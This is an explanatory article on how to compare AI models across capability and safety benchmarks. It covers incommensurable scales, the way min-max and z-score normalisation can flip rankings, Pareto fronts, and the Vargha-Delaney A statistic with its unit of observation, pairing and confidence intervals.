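# Ranking AI models across benchmarks with the Vargha-Delaney statistic and Pareto dominance

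## Why can scores from different AI benchmarks not simply be averaged?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring an AI model on them. Companies and outside testers run each new model through many benchmarks, which together form an evaluation suite. Capability benchmarks measure what a model can do, such as write software or answer scientific questions. Safety benchmarks measure how it behaves, such as whether it helps a user who wants to do harm or misleads a user with no harmful intent. Someone choosing between two models has a row of scores for each and needs an overall comparison. Averaging each row makes sense only if the scores share a scale, and in current AI evaluation they often do not.

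### Minutes, percentages and ratings

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures capability with a "time horizon". According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the testers estimate how long a skilled person needs for each of more than a hundred software tasks. They then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5, a model from 2025, it was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was then using. Later that year, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting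 harder to measure.

Safety results more often come as percentages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports how often several of the company's models responded harmlessly to harmful requests in seven languages. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time and the earlier Opus 5 96.34%. Equivalently, their harmful response rates were 5.33% and 3.66%.

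The same document also contains ratings from roughly 4,100 simulated sessions per model. In each session, one AI system probed the model and a second, the judge, scored the transcript on several dozen kinds of behaviour, with 10 as the highest score. Anthropic has released a toolkit, Petri, that works this way. Petri's judge rates each behaviour from 1 to 10, and a high score is usually bad ("concerning") but occasionally good ("admirable"), according to *Interpreting Results*, Meridian Labs' guide to the toolkit. Meridian Labs advises looking at differences between runs rather than absolute scores, because judges are not perfectly calibrated across kinds of behaviour.

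Suppose model X has a time horizon of 300 minutes and complies with 4% of harmful requests, while model Y has a horizon of 100 minutes and complies with 1%. To make higher scores better on both measures, we can count the percentage of harmful requests each model does not comply with. X then scores 300 and 96, and Y scores 100 and 99, so X has the higher average, 198 to 99.5. But if the horizons are given in days instead of minutes, Y has the higher average, 49.5 to 48.1, even though neither model has changed.

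Scores from different benchmarks are incommensurable, meaning that there is no agreed way to convert one into another. *COPA* (Javaloy, Vergari and Valera, 2025) likens the problem to combining kilograms with metres. The problem can remain even when scores share a unit. Anthropic reports its tests of longer, multi-turn conversations in percent for every risk area, but warns against comparing the areas with one another because each has its own grading rubric. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) argues that the problem affects the whole field, which has produced many tests but very little theory of what their numbers measure.

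### What each kind of scale permits

Which arithmetic operations are meaningful for a score depends on its scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens distinguished four types of scale, and his scheme is now standard. The simplest, the nominal scale, consists of labels without an order, so it can't be used for ranking. The other three differ in which changes can be made to the numbers without losing information.

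| Scale | Harmless changes | A statement that survives them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any relabelling that keeps the order | X scored higher than Y | Stage of a cancer |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | The gap between X and Y is twice the gap between Y and Z | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive constant | X scored three times as much as Y | Time in seconds |

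*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that Celsius is not a ratio scale because it has no absolute zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models* (2025) lists the median and the mode, but not the mean, as suitable averages for ordinal data.

When ratings are only ordinal, which model has the better mean can depend on the numbers chosen for the scale. Suppose a judge rates three transcripts from model P at 1, 1 and 9, and three from model Q at 4, 4 and 4, where a higher rating means worse behaviour. P has the better mean, 3.67 against 4. But the judge could equally have used 2 instead of 4, since 2 still lies between 1 and 9. Q's mean would then be 2, which is better than P's. P has the better median in both cases (1 against 4, then 1 against 2).

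The best evidence on whether judge ratings are only ordinal comes from a related task. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) had nine language models rate social media comments on a ten-item hate speech questionnaire, with five possible answers for most items. It then estimated how hateful a comment had to be for a rater to move from each answer to the next. On a sound scale, these thresholds rise with each step, so a comment must be more hateful to get "strongly agree" than "agree". For the items on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were in no consistent order. The models still ranked the comments much as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.916. The study used social media comments rather than transcripts of AI behaviour, and mostly five-point rather than ten-point scales, but it gives a reason to trust the order of a judge's ratings more than the spacing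 between them.

When scores are times, their ratios are the same in any unit, but the relative size of two improvements still depends on whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes how METR fits its curve to the logarithm of human completion time, a scale on which equal steps are equal multiples. On that scale, going from 20 to 100 minutes (five times as long) is a bigger advance than going from 100 to 300 (three times as long), even though it adds only 80 minutes rather than 200.

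The human times are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, found that a plausible systematic error in these times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the error affected every model equally, X would still have three times Y's horizon, but the 200-minute gap between them could be anything from 87 to 460 minutes.

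Percentages are similarly ambiguous. Changes in the violation rate from 4% to 1% and from 40% to 37% are both drops of three percentage points, but the first removes three quarters of the violations and the second removes less than a tenth.

### Why rescaling does not settle the matter

The usual remedy is normalisation, which means rescaling the scores so that one can add or average them. In its most common form, min-max normalisation, the worst model on each benchmark receives 0, the best receives 1, and the rest fall in between:

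rescaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

When lower scores are better, one subtracts the result from 1. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on a model that makes predictions from tables of data, uses this formula, and so does the leaderboard of *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that do data science. The formula solves the problem with minutes and days because the unit cancels out, but the ends of the scale now depend on which other models are in the comparison.

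If a third model, Z, is added with a horizon of 20 minutes and 2% violations, Y leads X. If Z has 40% violations instead, X leads Y.

| | Minutes, rescaled | Violations, rescaled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Z has 2% violations* | | | |
| X (300 minutes, 4%) | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Y (100 minutes, 1%) | 0.29 | 1.00 | **0.64** |
| Z (20 minutes, 2%) | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| *Z has 40% violations* | | | |
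| X (300 minutes, 4%) | 1.00 | 0.92 | **0.96** |
| Y (100 minutes, 1%) | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Z (20 minutes, 40%) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

X and Y have the same results in both halves of the table, but the weight of violations relative to horizons changes. In the upper half, violations span 3 percentage points and horizons span 280 minutes, so one point of violations offsets about 93 minutes, and X's three extra points outweigh its 200-minute lead. In the lower half, violations span 39 points, so one point offsets only about 7 minutes, and the same three points hardly matter. The order of X and Y switches when Z's violations pass 5.2%. A developer could in principle raise its own model's rank by adding a sufficiently bad competitor to the table.

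The leader can also depend on whether the average uses horizons in minutes or their logarithms. If Z has 7% violations, X leads Y by 0.75 to 0.64 with minutes, but Y leads X by 0.80 to 0.75 with logarithms.

Other formulas, such as the z-score, have the same weakness. A z-score measures how many standard deviations a model's score lies above or below the mean of all the models, so it also depends on which other models are included. With z-scores, Y leads by 0.36 to 0.01 in the first case above, and X leads by 0.99 to 0.23 in the second. *ScoringBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that work on tabular data, reports a z-score ranking alongside one based on ranks, and treats a large disagreement over the top places as a sign that the winners depend on the choice of method.

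One can also fix the ends of the scale in advance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes such a scheme, with a lower and an upper reference score for each benchmark. Adding a new model then cannot change how two older models compare, but whoever picks the references also decides how many minutes offset one violation. Beam's developers raised the upper references as stronger models appeared, and they caution that aggregate scores are comparable only when computed with the same references.

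Not every ranking will flip. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which ranks benchmarks rather than models, divides scores that have no natural ceiling by 1.25 times the best score observed. Changing that factor barely altered its ranking, and at least 19 of the top 20 benchmarks stayed in the top 20. This result covers only the choice of factor and does not show what happens when a new and unusual model is added to the list.

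### Pareto dominance

A more cautious approach is to avoid deciding how many points on one benchmark make up for a point lost on another. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) gives a reason for doing so when evaluating the explanations that AI systems offer for their answers. An explanation can be plausible to the reader without being faithful to how the system reached its answer, and no single score can capture two qualities that vary independently. The same holds for a model's skill and safety.

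Pareto dominance is the standard way to compare options without combining the criteria into one score. Once every score is oriented so that higher is better, model a, with scores a₁, …, aₖ on k benchmarks, dominates model b, with scores b₁, …, bₖ, if aᵢ ≥ bᵢ on every benchmark and aᵢ > bᵢ on at least one. The models that no other model dominates form the non-dominated set, or Pareto front.

In the example above, Y dominates Z whether Z has 2% or 40% violations, since Y handles longer tasks and complies with fewer harmful requests. Neither X nor Y dominates the other, and Z's results cannot change that because the comparison uses only the scores of X and Y.

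Sorting the models into successive fronts gives something closer to a ranking. The first front is the non-dominated set. The second contains the models that are non-dominated once the first front is removed, and so on until no model is left. In a real example, Anthropic measured both its models' harmless answers to harmful requests and how often the models refused harmless requests, where a lower figure is better.

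| Model | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | Front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | 1 |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 1 |
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 1 |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 2 |

Fable 5 beats Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 on both measures, which puts those two in the second front. They share it because Sonnet 5 does better on harmful requests and Opus 5 does better on harmless ones. A model in a higher front does not necessarily dominate every model below it. Fable 5.1 is in the first front because of its zero refusals, but Sonnet 5 does two points better on harmful requests. The gaps between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are so small that they lie within the margins of error Anthropic gives.

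Pareto dominance doesn't require weights or a common unit. Javaloy and colleagues point out that transforming a benchmark's scores doesn't change the Pareto fronts if the order of the scores stays the same, so it doesn't matter whether times are given in minutes or as logarithms.

Pareto dominance can leave a ranking incomplete. On a public leaderboard with 2,148 language models, six performance benchmarks and a measure of running cost, Javaloy and colleagues found 487 models, none of which dominated another. A buyer would need some other way to choose among them. Some evaluators accept an incomplete ranking. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for choosing a model for a particular business application. The system computes Pareto sets, does not compare results from different test conditions, and offers no universal ranking.

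The scores being compared can also cause problems. If they are averages of a judge's ratings, a harmless relabelling of single ratings can reverse their order, as in the P and Q example, and so reverse the dominance relation. One answer is to replace the difference between two averages with an ordinal effect size, which measures how consistently one model does better. One such measure, the Vargha-Delaney A statistic, is the chance that a randomly drawn result from one model beats a randomly drawn result from the other, with a tie counted as half. P has the better rating in six of the nine possible pairings with Q, and it still does after the 4s become 2s. One would compute A on each benchmark separately and then apply Pareto dominance to the resulting values. Researchers published this combination in 2018 as a way of comparing search algorithms, but nobody appears to have published a test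 of it on a mixed suite of safety and capability benchmarks.

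## What does the Vargha-Delaney A statistic measure?

The Vargha-Delaney A statistic compares two models one pair of observations at a time. An observation is a single scored thing, such as a judge's rating of one answer. If X is a random observation from the first model, Y is one from the second, and higher scores are better, then

A = P(X > Y) + ½ P(X = Y)

A is 1 when every observation from the first model beats every observation from the second, and 0 in the opposite case. It is 0.5 when wins and losses are equally likely. Because ties count as half a win, two identical models get 0.5 however often they tie. Swapping the models turns A into 1 − A.

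Many researchers report Cliff's delta instead, which is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing:

δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y) = 2A − 1

Delta ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 for an even match. You can calculate either number from the other, so which one to use is a matter of preference.

### Computing A

Suppose a judge rates three answers from the first model at 5, 7 and 8, and three from the second at 4, 7 and 7. Comparing each rating in the first set with each in the second gives nine results for the first model:

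| | 4 | 7 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | win | loss | loss |
| **7** | win | tie | tie |
| **8** | win | win | win |

With five wins, two ties and two losses, A = (5 + ½ × 2) / 9 = 0.67 and δ = (5 − 2) / 9 = 0.33.

Counting pairs becomes slow for large samples. Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *A Practical Guide for Using Statistical Tests to Assess Randomized Algorithms*, give a formula that uses ranks instead:

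A = (R₁/m − (m + 1)/2) / n

Here m and n are the numbers of observations from the first and second model, and R₁ is the sum of the first model's ranks when all the observations are sorted together from lowest to highest. Tied observations each get the average of the ranks they span. In the example, the sorted ratings are 4, 5, 7, 7, 7 and 8. The three 7s span ranks 3 to 5, so each gets rank 4. The first model's ranks are 2, 4 and 6, so R₁ = 12 and A = (12/3 − 2) / 3 = 0.67, as before.

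The formula works because an observation's rank reflects how many others it beats, including others from its own model. Subtracting m(m + 1)/2 from R₁ removes the comparisons within the first model and leaves U, the statistic used in the Mann-Whitney test. This test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, checks whether chance alone could explain a difference between two samples. Emerson (2011), in *Some Observations on the Wilcoxon Rank Sum Test*, defines U as the number of wins plus half the number of ties, which is 6 in the example. A is U divided by the number of pairs, mn.

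According to Ruscio and Gera (2013), in *Generalizations and Extensions of the Probability of Superiority Effect Size Estimator*, the letter A refers to the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a common measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here, the score is an answer's rating, and one can guess which model wrote the answer by crediting every answer rated at or above some cut-off to the first model. The curve plots the share of the first model's answers that this rule credits correctly against the share of the second model's answers that it credits to the first by mistake. In the example, a cut-off of 8 correctly credits a third of the first model's answers and makes no mistakes. A cut-off of 7 correctly credits two thirds of the first model's answers, but also miscredits two thirds of the second model's. A cut-off of 5 correctly credits all of the first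 model's answers with no further mistakes. If straight lines join these points and the bottom-left and top-right corners of the plot, the area below them is again 0.67.

An A computed from a sample is an estimate, and nine comparisons among six ratings contain much less information than nine independent trials would. Feng and Cliff (2004), in *Monte Carlo Evaluation of Ordinal d with Improved Confidence Interval*, tested two kinds of confidence interval for delta on simulated samples of 10 and 30 observations. The intended false alarm rate was 5%, but with the traditional symmetric interval it could exceed 6% when a sample was small. An asymmetric interval kept it at or below the intended rate. For the six ratings above, the asymmetric formula (with the usual normal value of 1.96) gives a 95% interval for A of roughly 0.25 to 0.92, so three ratings per model are far too few to show which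 model is better.

### Why a change of scale leaves A untouched

A depends only on which score is higher in each comparison, or whether the two tie. Applying the same strictly increasing function f to every score therefore leaves A unchanged, because f(x) > f(y) exactly when x > y, and f(x) = f(y) exactly when x = y. For example, A is the same whether times are measured in minutes or days, or converted to logarithms. It also stays the same if the points on a ten-point rating scale are relabelled 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on.

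The change has to apply to both models' individual observations, before averaging, and keep different scores different. A pass mark of 7 breaks the second condition: both sets of ratings in the example become one fail and two passes, and A drops from 0.67 to 0.5.

Arcuri and Briand explain why a measure without units is useful when the tests differ. Suppose two algorithms, X and Y, look for faults in computer programs and are compared by the average number of test runs each needs to trigger the first failure. On one program, X needs 100 runs and Y needs 1. On another, X needs 100,000 and Y needs 200,000. The differences (X minus Y) are 99 and −100,000, so the second program would far outweigh the first in any average. Yet X is only twice as fast as Y on the second program and 100 times slower on the first.

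Benchmarks for AI models pose the same problem. An A of 0.67 means that the first model wins about two comparisons in three, counting each tie as half a win, whether the benchmark is scored in minutes or by a judge. The same A may not matter equally on both benchmarks, but computing it doesn't require deciding how many minutes a rating point is worth. Unlike a min-max normalised score, A for two models can't change when a third is added, because it uses only those two models' observations.

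*Ordinal data* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, argues that methods of this kind are not truly ordinal, because rank tests replace the scores with ranks and then do arithmetic on the ranks, which are themselves numerical scores. Replacing the ranks with a different set of increasing scores could change the winner. The winner is certain to be the same under all such scorings only if one model stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as likely as the other to score above any given threshold. For example, a model rated 5, 7 and 8 dominates one rated 4, 7 and 7, so no set of increasing scores can give the second model the higher mean.

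The harmfulness ratings discussed earlier, 1, 1 and 9 for model P and 4, 4 and 4 for model Q, are a different case because P has the two best ratings and also the worst one. A is 0.67 in P's favour whatever the labels, but only because it counts one very bad answer as no worse than any other loss. The post compares such choices to asking how many heart attacks are as bad as one death, a question that can't be answered from the order of the outcomes alone. A's invariance to the labels therefore doesn't remove the need for a judgement about trade-offs within a benchmark, since counting every loss equally is itself such a judgement.

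### Where the statistic came from

The idea behind the A statistic is older than its current name. Feng and Cliff trace the use of P(X > Y) as a measure to a 1956 paper by Birnbaum. According to Metsämuuronen (2025), in *Five New Nonparametric Estimators of Common Language Effect Size*, Cureton proposed the rank-biserial correlation in the same year. This correlation is the share of favourable pairs minus the share of unfavourable ones, and for two groups it equals Cliff's delta.

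In 1992 McGraw and Wong presented the probability as a "common language effect size" that people without statistical training could understand. In their main example, which Wuensch (2015) goes through in *CL*, young men in the United States had a mean height of 69.7 inches (standard deviation 2.8) and young women 64.3 inches (standard deviation 2.6). If heights are normally distributed, a randomly chosen man is taller than a randomly chosen woman 92% of the time. Wuensch is not convinced that this is easier to grasp, since "naive persons have some funny ideas about probabilities".

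McGraw and Wong's formula relied on that normal distribution. Cliff's 1993 work on delta dropped the assumption and compared the observations directly. *A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics* (Vargha and Delaney, 2000) then generalised McGraw and Wong's measure into A, which applies to any variable that is at least ordinal. One reason for the revision was ties, which are rare in continuous data such as heights but common on a seven-point scale. McGraw and Wong had suggested an adaptation for data with ties, but Ruscio and Gera report that Vargha and Delaney found conceptual weaknesses in it. A needs no adaptation because its definition already includes the half credit for ties.

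The statistic goes by several names. Some researchers call A the "probability of superiority", a term that others reserve for a measure with slightly different notation. Metsämuuronen shows that the two formulas are algebraically identical for two groups. A rough count of Google Scholar results in November 2024 suggested that these measures were becoming more common, but they were still much rarer than Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation.

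The main push for using A to compare algorithms came from software engineering. Arcuri and Briand reviewed 16 papers from 2009 that used randomised algorithms, which can give a different result on every run. Only five papers included any statistical test, only six showed at least 30 runs, and none reported a unit-free effect size. Arcuri and Briand advised running each algorithm at least 1,000 times on every problem where possible, applying the Mann-Whitney test, and reporting A with a confidence interval. With that many runs, almost any difference becomes statistically significant, so a significance test alone helps little in choosing an algorithm. They preferred A to Cohen's d because d assumes roughly normal data, while the results of search algorithms are often heavily skewed.

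### Small, medium and large

By convention, an A of 0.56 is a small effect, 0.64 a medium one and 0.71 a large one. Fiel Peres, in *Effect sizes for nonparametric tests*, attributes these cut-offs to Vargha and Delaney. The cut-offs match Cohen's d values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which Cohen had labelled small, medium and large.

The match follows from a short calculation. Suppose both models' scores are normally distributed with the same standard deviation σ, and their means differ by dσ. The difference X − Y is then also normal, with mean dσ and standard deviation √2 σ. The chance that it is above zero is

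A = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Putting in 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 gives 0.556, 0.638 and 0.714. For data that are skewed or differ in spread, an A of 0.64 no longer corresponds to a d of 0.5.

A second, higher set of cut-offs is also in use. In *Using Cliff’s Delta as a Non-Parametric Effect Size Measure*, Meissel and Yao (2024) arrive at it by treating delta as the share of two distributions that does not overlap and looking up the d that corresponds to that share.

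| Label | Cohen's d | A | Delta from A | Delta from non-overlap | The latter as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.147 | 0.574 |
| Medium | 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.665 |
| Large | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.474 | 0.737 |

However, delta and non-overlap are different quantities. For normal data with a d of 0.5, the non-overlap is 33% but delta is 0.28, so the first set is the one that corresponds to Cohen's values. AI researchers still use the second. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) applies it to judge scores of neighbouring model tiers, and *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) applies it to the brands that language models recommend. The choice of set can change how an effect is labelled. In Fiel Peres's example, which compares blood sugar in two groups, A is 0.65 and delta is 0.30. Fiel Peres calls this effect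 medium, but it is small by the second set.

Neither set is tied to practical importance. Cohen warned that the labels are relative to the field and even to the research method, according to *Enhancing statistical inference in psychological research via prospective and retrospective design analysis* (2019). His example of a small effect was the difference in height between 15- and 16-year-old girls. Fiel Peres notes that a "large" d of 0.8 can amount to a blood sugar difference of 0.2 mmol/L, which is clinically negligible in many contexts. An important difference can also fall short of "small". A model that complies with 1% of harmful requests rather than 4% has an A of only 0.515 when each observation is a single request.

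### Neither means nor medians

An A above 0.5 does not imply that the first model has the higher mean or median. Emerson calls the belief that the Wilcoxon test compares medians erroneous, and the test does not compare means either. If one model stochastically dominates the other, its mean and median are at least as high as the other's, and its A is at least 0.5. Without dominance, A, the mean and the median can rank the two models differently, in any combination.

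One of Emerson's constructions also works for judge ratings, where higher is better. Suppose the first model receives a 2 on seven of ten answers and a 6 on the other three, while the second receives a 1 on four and a 5 on six. The first model's 6s beat all of the second model's ratings, and its 2s beat only the 1s, so A = 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. By the usual cut-offs, this is a small advantage for the first model, even though its mean is lower (3.2 against 3.4) and its median is much lower (2 against 5).

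The first model does win 58 of the 100 possible comparisons, but many of those wins are by a single point, a rating of 2 against a rating of 1. A user who needs answers rated 5 or better would get them from the second model six times in ten and from the first only three times in ten.

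## What counts as one observation when the statistic is applied to AI models?

The A statistic depends on what counts as one observation, though not on the units of the scores. An observation could be a single test item, a complete run of the benchmark or a freshly trained copy of the model. The same two models can have an A close to 0.5 under one choice and close to 1 under another.

### From single items to whole runs

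Many benchmarks give each item a pass or a fail. Suppose the first model passes a share p of the items and the second a share q. If we draw one result at random from each model, the first wins when it passes and the second fails, which has probability p(1 − q). It loses with probability q(1 − p). Cliff's delta is the difference between the two, and the pq terms cancel, leaving δ = p − q. Since A = ½ + δ/2,

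A = ½ + (p − q)/2

A model that passes 95% of items has an A of only 0.525 against one that passes 90%, because 86% of the comparisons are ties. The usual cut-offs for a small, medium and large effect (0.56, 0.64 and 0.71) correspond to gaps in pass rate of 12, 28 and 42 percentage points. Even a perfect model has an A of only 0.55 against one that passes 90%.

For results with only two outcomes, Arcuri and Briand recommend the odds ratio instead of A. Pass rates of 95% and 90% correspond to odds of 19 to 1 and 9 to 1, so the odds ratio is 2.1. For pass rates of 55% and 50% it is only 1.2, although A is 0.525 in both cases. The odds ratio therefore shows differences in failure rates more clearly when failures are rare. But it isn't defined for minutes or ratings, so it can't replace A on every benchmark in a mixed suite.

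Now let an observation be a whole run of n independent items, scored by the number of passes. The first model's score has mean np and variance np(1 − p), and the second's has mean nq and variance nq(1 − q). The difference between two runs is roughly normal when n is large, with mean n(p − q) and a variance equal to the sum of the two. The chance that the first model's run wins is then

A ≈ Φ(√n (p − q) / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)))

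where Φ is again the standard normal distribution function. For 95% against 90%, the denominator is 0.371. With 100 items A is Φ(1.35), or 0.91, and with 1,000 it is Φ(4.26), which is almost exactly 1.

| One observation | A for 95% against 90% |
|---|---|
| One item | 0.525 |
| A run of 20 items | 0.72 |
| A run of 100 items | 0.91 |
| A run of 1,000 items | 0.99999 |

The models are the same in every row. Luck matters less in a longer run, so A approaches 1 for any gap, however small. When A is computed from the scores of whole runs, it therefore partly reflects the length of the benchmark, and 20 items are enough to turn a five-point gap into a "large" effect. The labels mean little without knowing what counted as an observation. Arcuri and Briand counted one run of a search algorithm on one problem. Applying the same cut-offs to single pass/fail items sets a much stricter standard.

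Developers often publish only one score per model on each benchmark. Two models can then be compared only once per benchmark, so A can only be 0, ½ or 1. A is at least ½ exactly when the first model's score is at least as high as the second's, so applying Pareto dominance to the A values gives the same result as applying it to the scores. A can add information to the published averages only if it is computed from results for individual items or repeated runs.

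With pass/fail items, the model with the higher pass rate has an A above 0.5 whether the observations are items or runs. With ratings, the choice can change the winner. In the earlier example based on Emerson's construction, comparing single answers gave the first model an A of 0.58 despite its lower mean rating. Comparing average ratings over runs of 100 answers instead lowers its A to about 0.23. Averaging also makes A depend on the rating labels again.

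### Which variation should count?

The run-level figures above assume that every run uses new items. Testers usually rerun a benchmark on the same items, so only the model's answers vary. Whether the items, the answers or both should vary depends on what A is meant to measure.

| What varies between observations | Question |
|---|---|
| The items | Would the model do better on new questions of the same kind? |
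| The model's answers to fixed items | Would it do better if it took the same test again? |
| The wording of the prompt | Would it still do better with different instructions? |
| The judge | Would another judge prefer it too? |
| The training seed (the random start of training) | Does this training method tend to produce better models? |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the variation in answers to a fixed question "prediction noise" and the variation from the choice of questions "data noise". The two variances add up to the total variance. In one of Wang's examples, two models answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. If both models always give the same answers, the second scores higher on every rerun, so its A is 1. With a different 100 questions, either score could easily change by five. If every run drew new questions,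 the second model's A would be about 0.61.

NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction in *New Report*, its summary of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The summary separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly on the first but not on the second. It also describes two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on one of them, which was about simple tables. A given gap in pass rates would therefore produce an A closer to 1 on that task than on the other if runs repeated the same questions, but not if each run drew new ones.

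On safety benchmarks, the choice of judge can affect scores more than the items or the prompt wording. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three AI judges grade 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and their disagreements over particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between items accounted for about 80% of the variance.

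Adding safety items would not remove the uncertainty about the judge. Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Five prompts and eight repetitions would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost. These figures are for an average score. The effect on a comparison may be smaller, because a judge that is equally strict with both models may not change their order. A tester can check this by computing A separately for each judge.

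Variation between training seeds matters to researchers who compare training methods, but someone choosing between two finished models can ignore it. Wang compared pairs of models that were identical except for their seed. Their results differed significantly more often than chance would predict on one benchmark, and less often on another.

### Comparing models on the same items

The ordinary A statistic compares every result from one model with every result from the other. When both models have answered the same items, one can instead compare them item by item. Ruscio and Gera give the version that Vargha and Delaney introduced for such paired data:

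paired A = (items won + ½ × items tied) / number of items

The paired A is the chance that the first model does better on a randomly chosen item. Suppose the first model scores 2, 3 and 1 on three items and the second scores 1, 2 and 3. The first wins on two of the three items, so its paired A is 0.67. But its ordinary A is 0.5, because each model has one 1, one 2 and one 3, and ordinary A ignores which score belongs to which item. If the items represent user requests, the paired version is more relevant, since a user will give the same request to whichever model they choose.

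The paired and unpaired versions of A always give the same value for pass/fail items. Let b be the share of items that only the first model passes and c the share that only the second passes. Paired A is ½ + (b − c)/2. Items that both models pass add equally to their pass rates, p and q, so b − c = p − q, and paired A equals the unpaired value, ½ + (p − q)/2.

Pairing still makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that out of 200 items both models pass 176, only the first passes 14, only the second passes 4, and both fail 6. The pass rates are 95% and 90%, and A is 0.525. The standard error of A is half that of the gap in pass rates:

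- Unpaired: ½ √((p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n) = 0.013, which gives a 95% interval of 0.499 to 0.551.
- Paired: ½ √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n) = 0.010, which gives 0.505 to 0.545.

Only the paired interval excludes 0.5. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains that pairing helps when models tend to fail the same questions, because the comparison then removes part of the variation in difficulty. Wang estimates that on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, at a pass rate of around 50%, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 points for significance and a paired one about 8. Pairing and averaging over many answers to each problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. These gaps correspond to item-level A values of about 0.555, 0.54 and 0.51 to 0.52. An unpaired comparison on a benchmark of this size can therefore barely detect an effect that is small by the usual cut-offs.

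However, averaging needs more care with A than with a mean. Suppose the first model passes every item 60% of the time and the second 50% of the time. With one answer per item, paired A is 0.55 on average. If the tester first averages many answers to each item, the first model scores higher on every item and A rises to 1. To reduce noise without changing what A measures, the tester can compare each of the first model's answers to an item with each of the second's, then average the resulting A values over the items.

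### Putting an interval around A

The bootstrap is a general way to estimate the uncertainty of A by recomputing it on many new samples. Each sample is drawn with replacement from the observed items and is the same size as the original, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. The middle 95% of the resulting values of A form a simple 95% confidence interval. In a paired comparison, both models' scores on an item are kept together when it is drawn. For two independent samples, Emerson suggests resampling each group separately.

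Ruscio and Gera recommend the bias-corrected and accelerated bootstrap, a refined version that did best in an earlier comparison of 12 methods. Its intervals can be lopsided, as they should be when A is far from 0.5. In one of their paired examples, with 83 people and 1,999 bootstrap samples, A was 0.83 and the interval ran from 0.729 to 0.892. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages over many questions. The same applies to A for pass/fail items, because A then depends only on the difference between two averages.

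When the observations are whole runs, the main difficulty is getting enough of them. Emerson derives an upper limit for the variance of A with m runs of one model and n of the other:

A(1 − A)(m + n − 1) / (mn)

If A is 0.91, the standard error could be as high as 0.17 with five runs of each model and 0.07 with thirty. The 1,000 runs that Arcuri and Briand recommend would lower that maximum to 0.013, but would require running each model on the whole benchmark 1,000 times.

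Items are often related, and treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. DROP, a reading test, has several questions about each passage. When Miller accounted for this grouping for some of Anthropic's models, the standard error of the average score tripled. For MGSM, which contains the same mathematics questions in several languages, it nearly doubled. The bootstrap can allow for this by resampling related items as a group, along with all repeated answers to each item. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all its paraphrases.

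### Many models and many benchmarks

K models form K(K − 1)/2 pairs on each benchmark, so ten models on eight benchmarks make 360 comparisons. If none of the models really differed, about 18 of these comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level.

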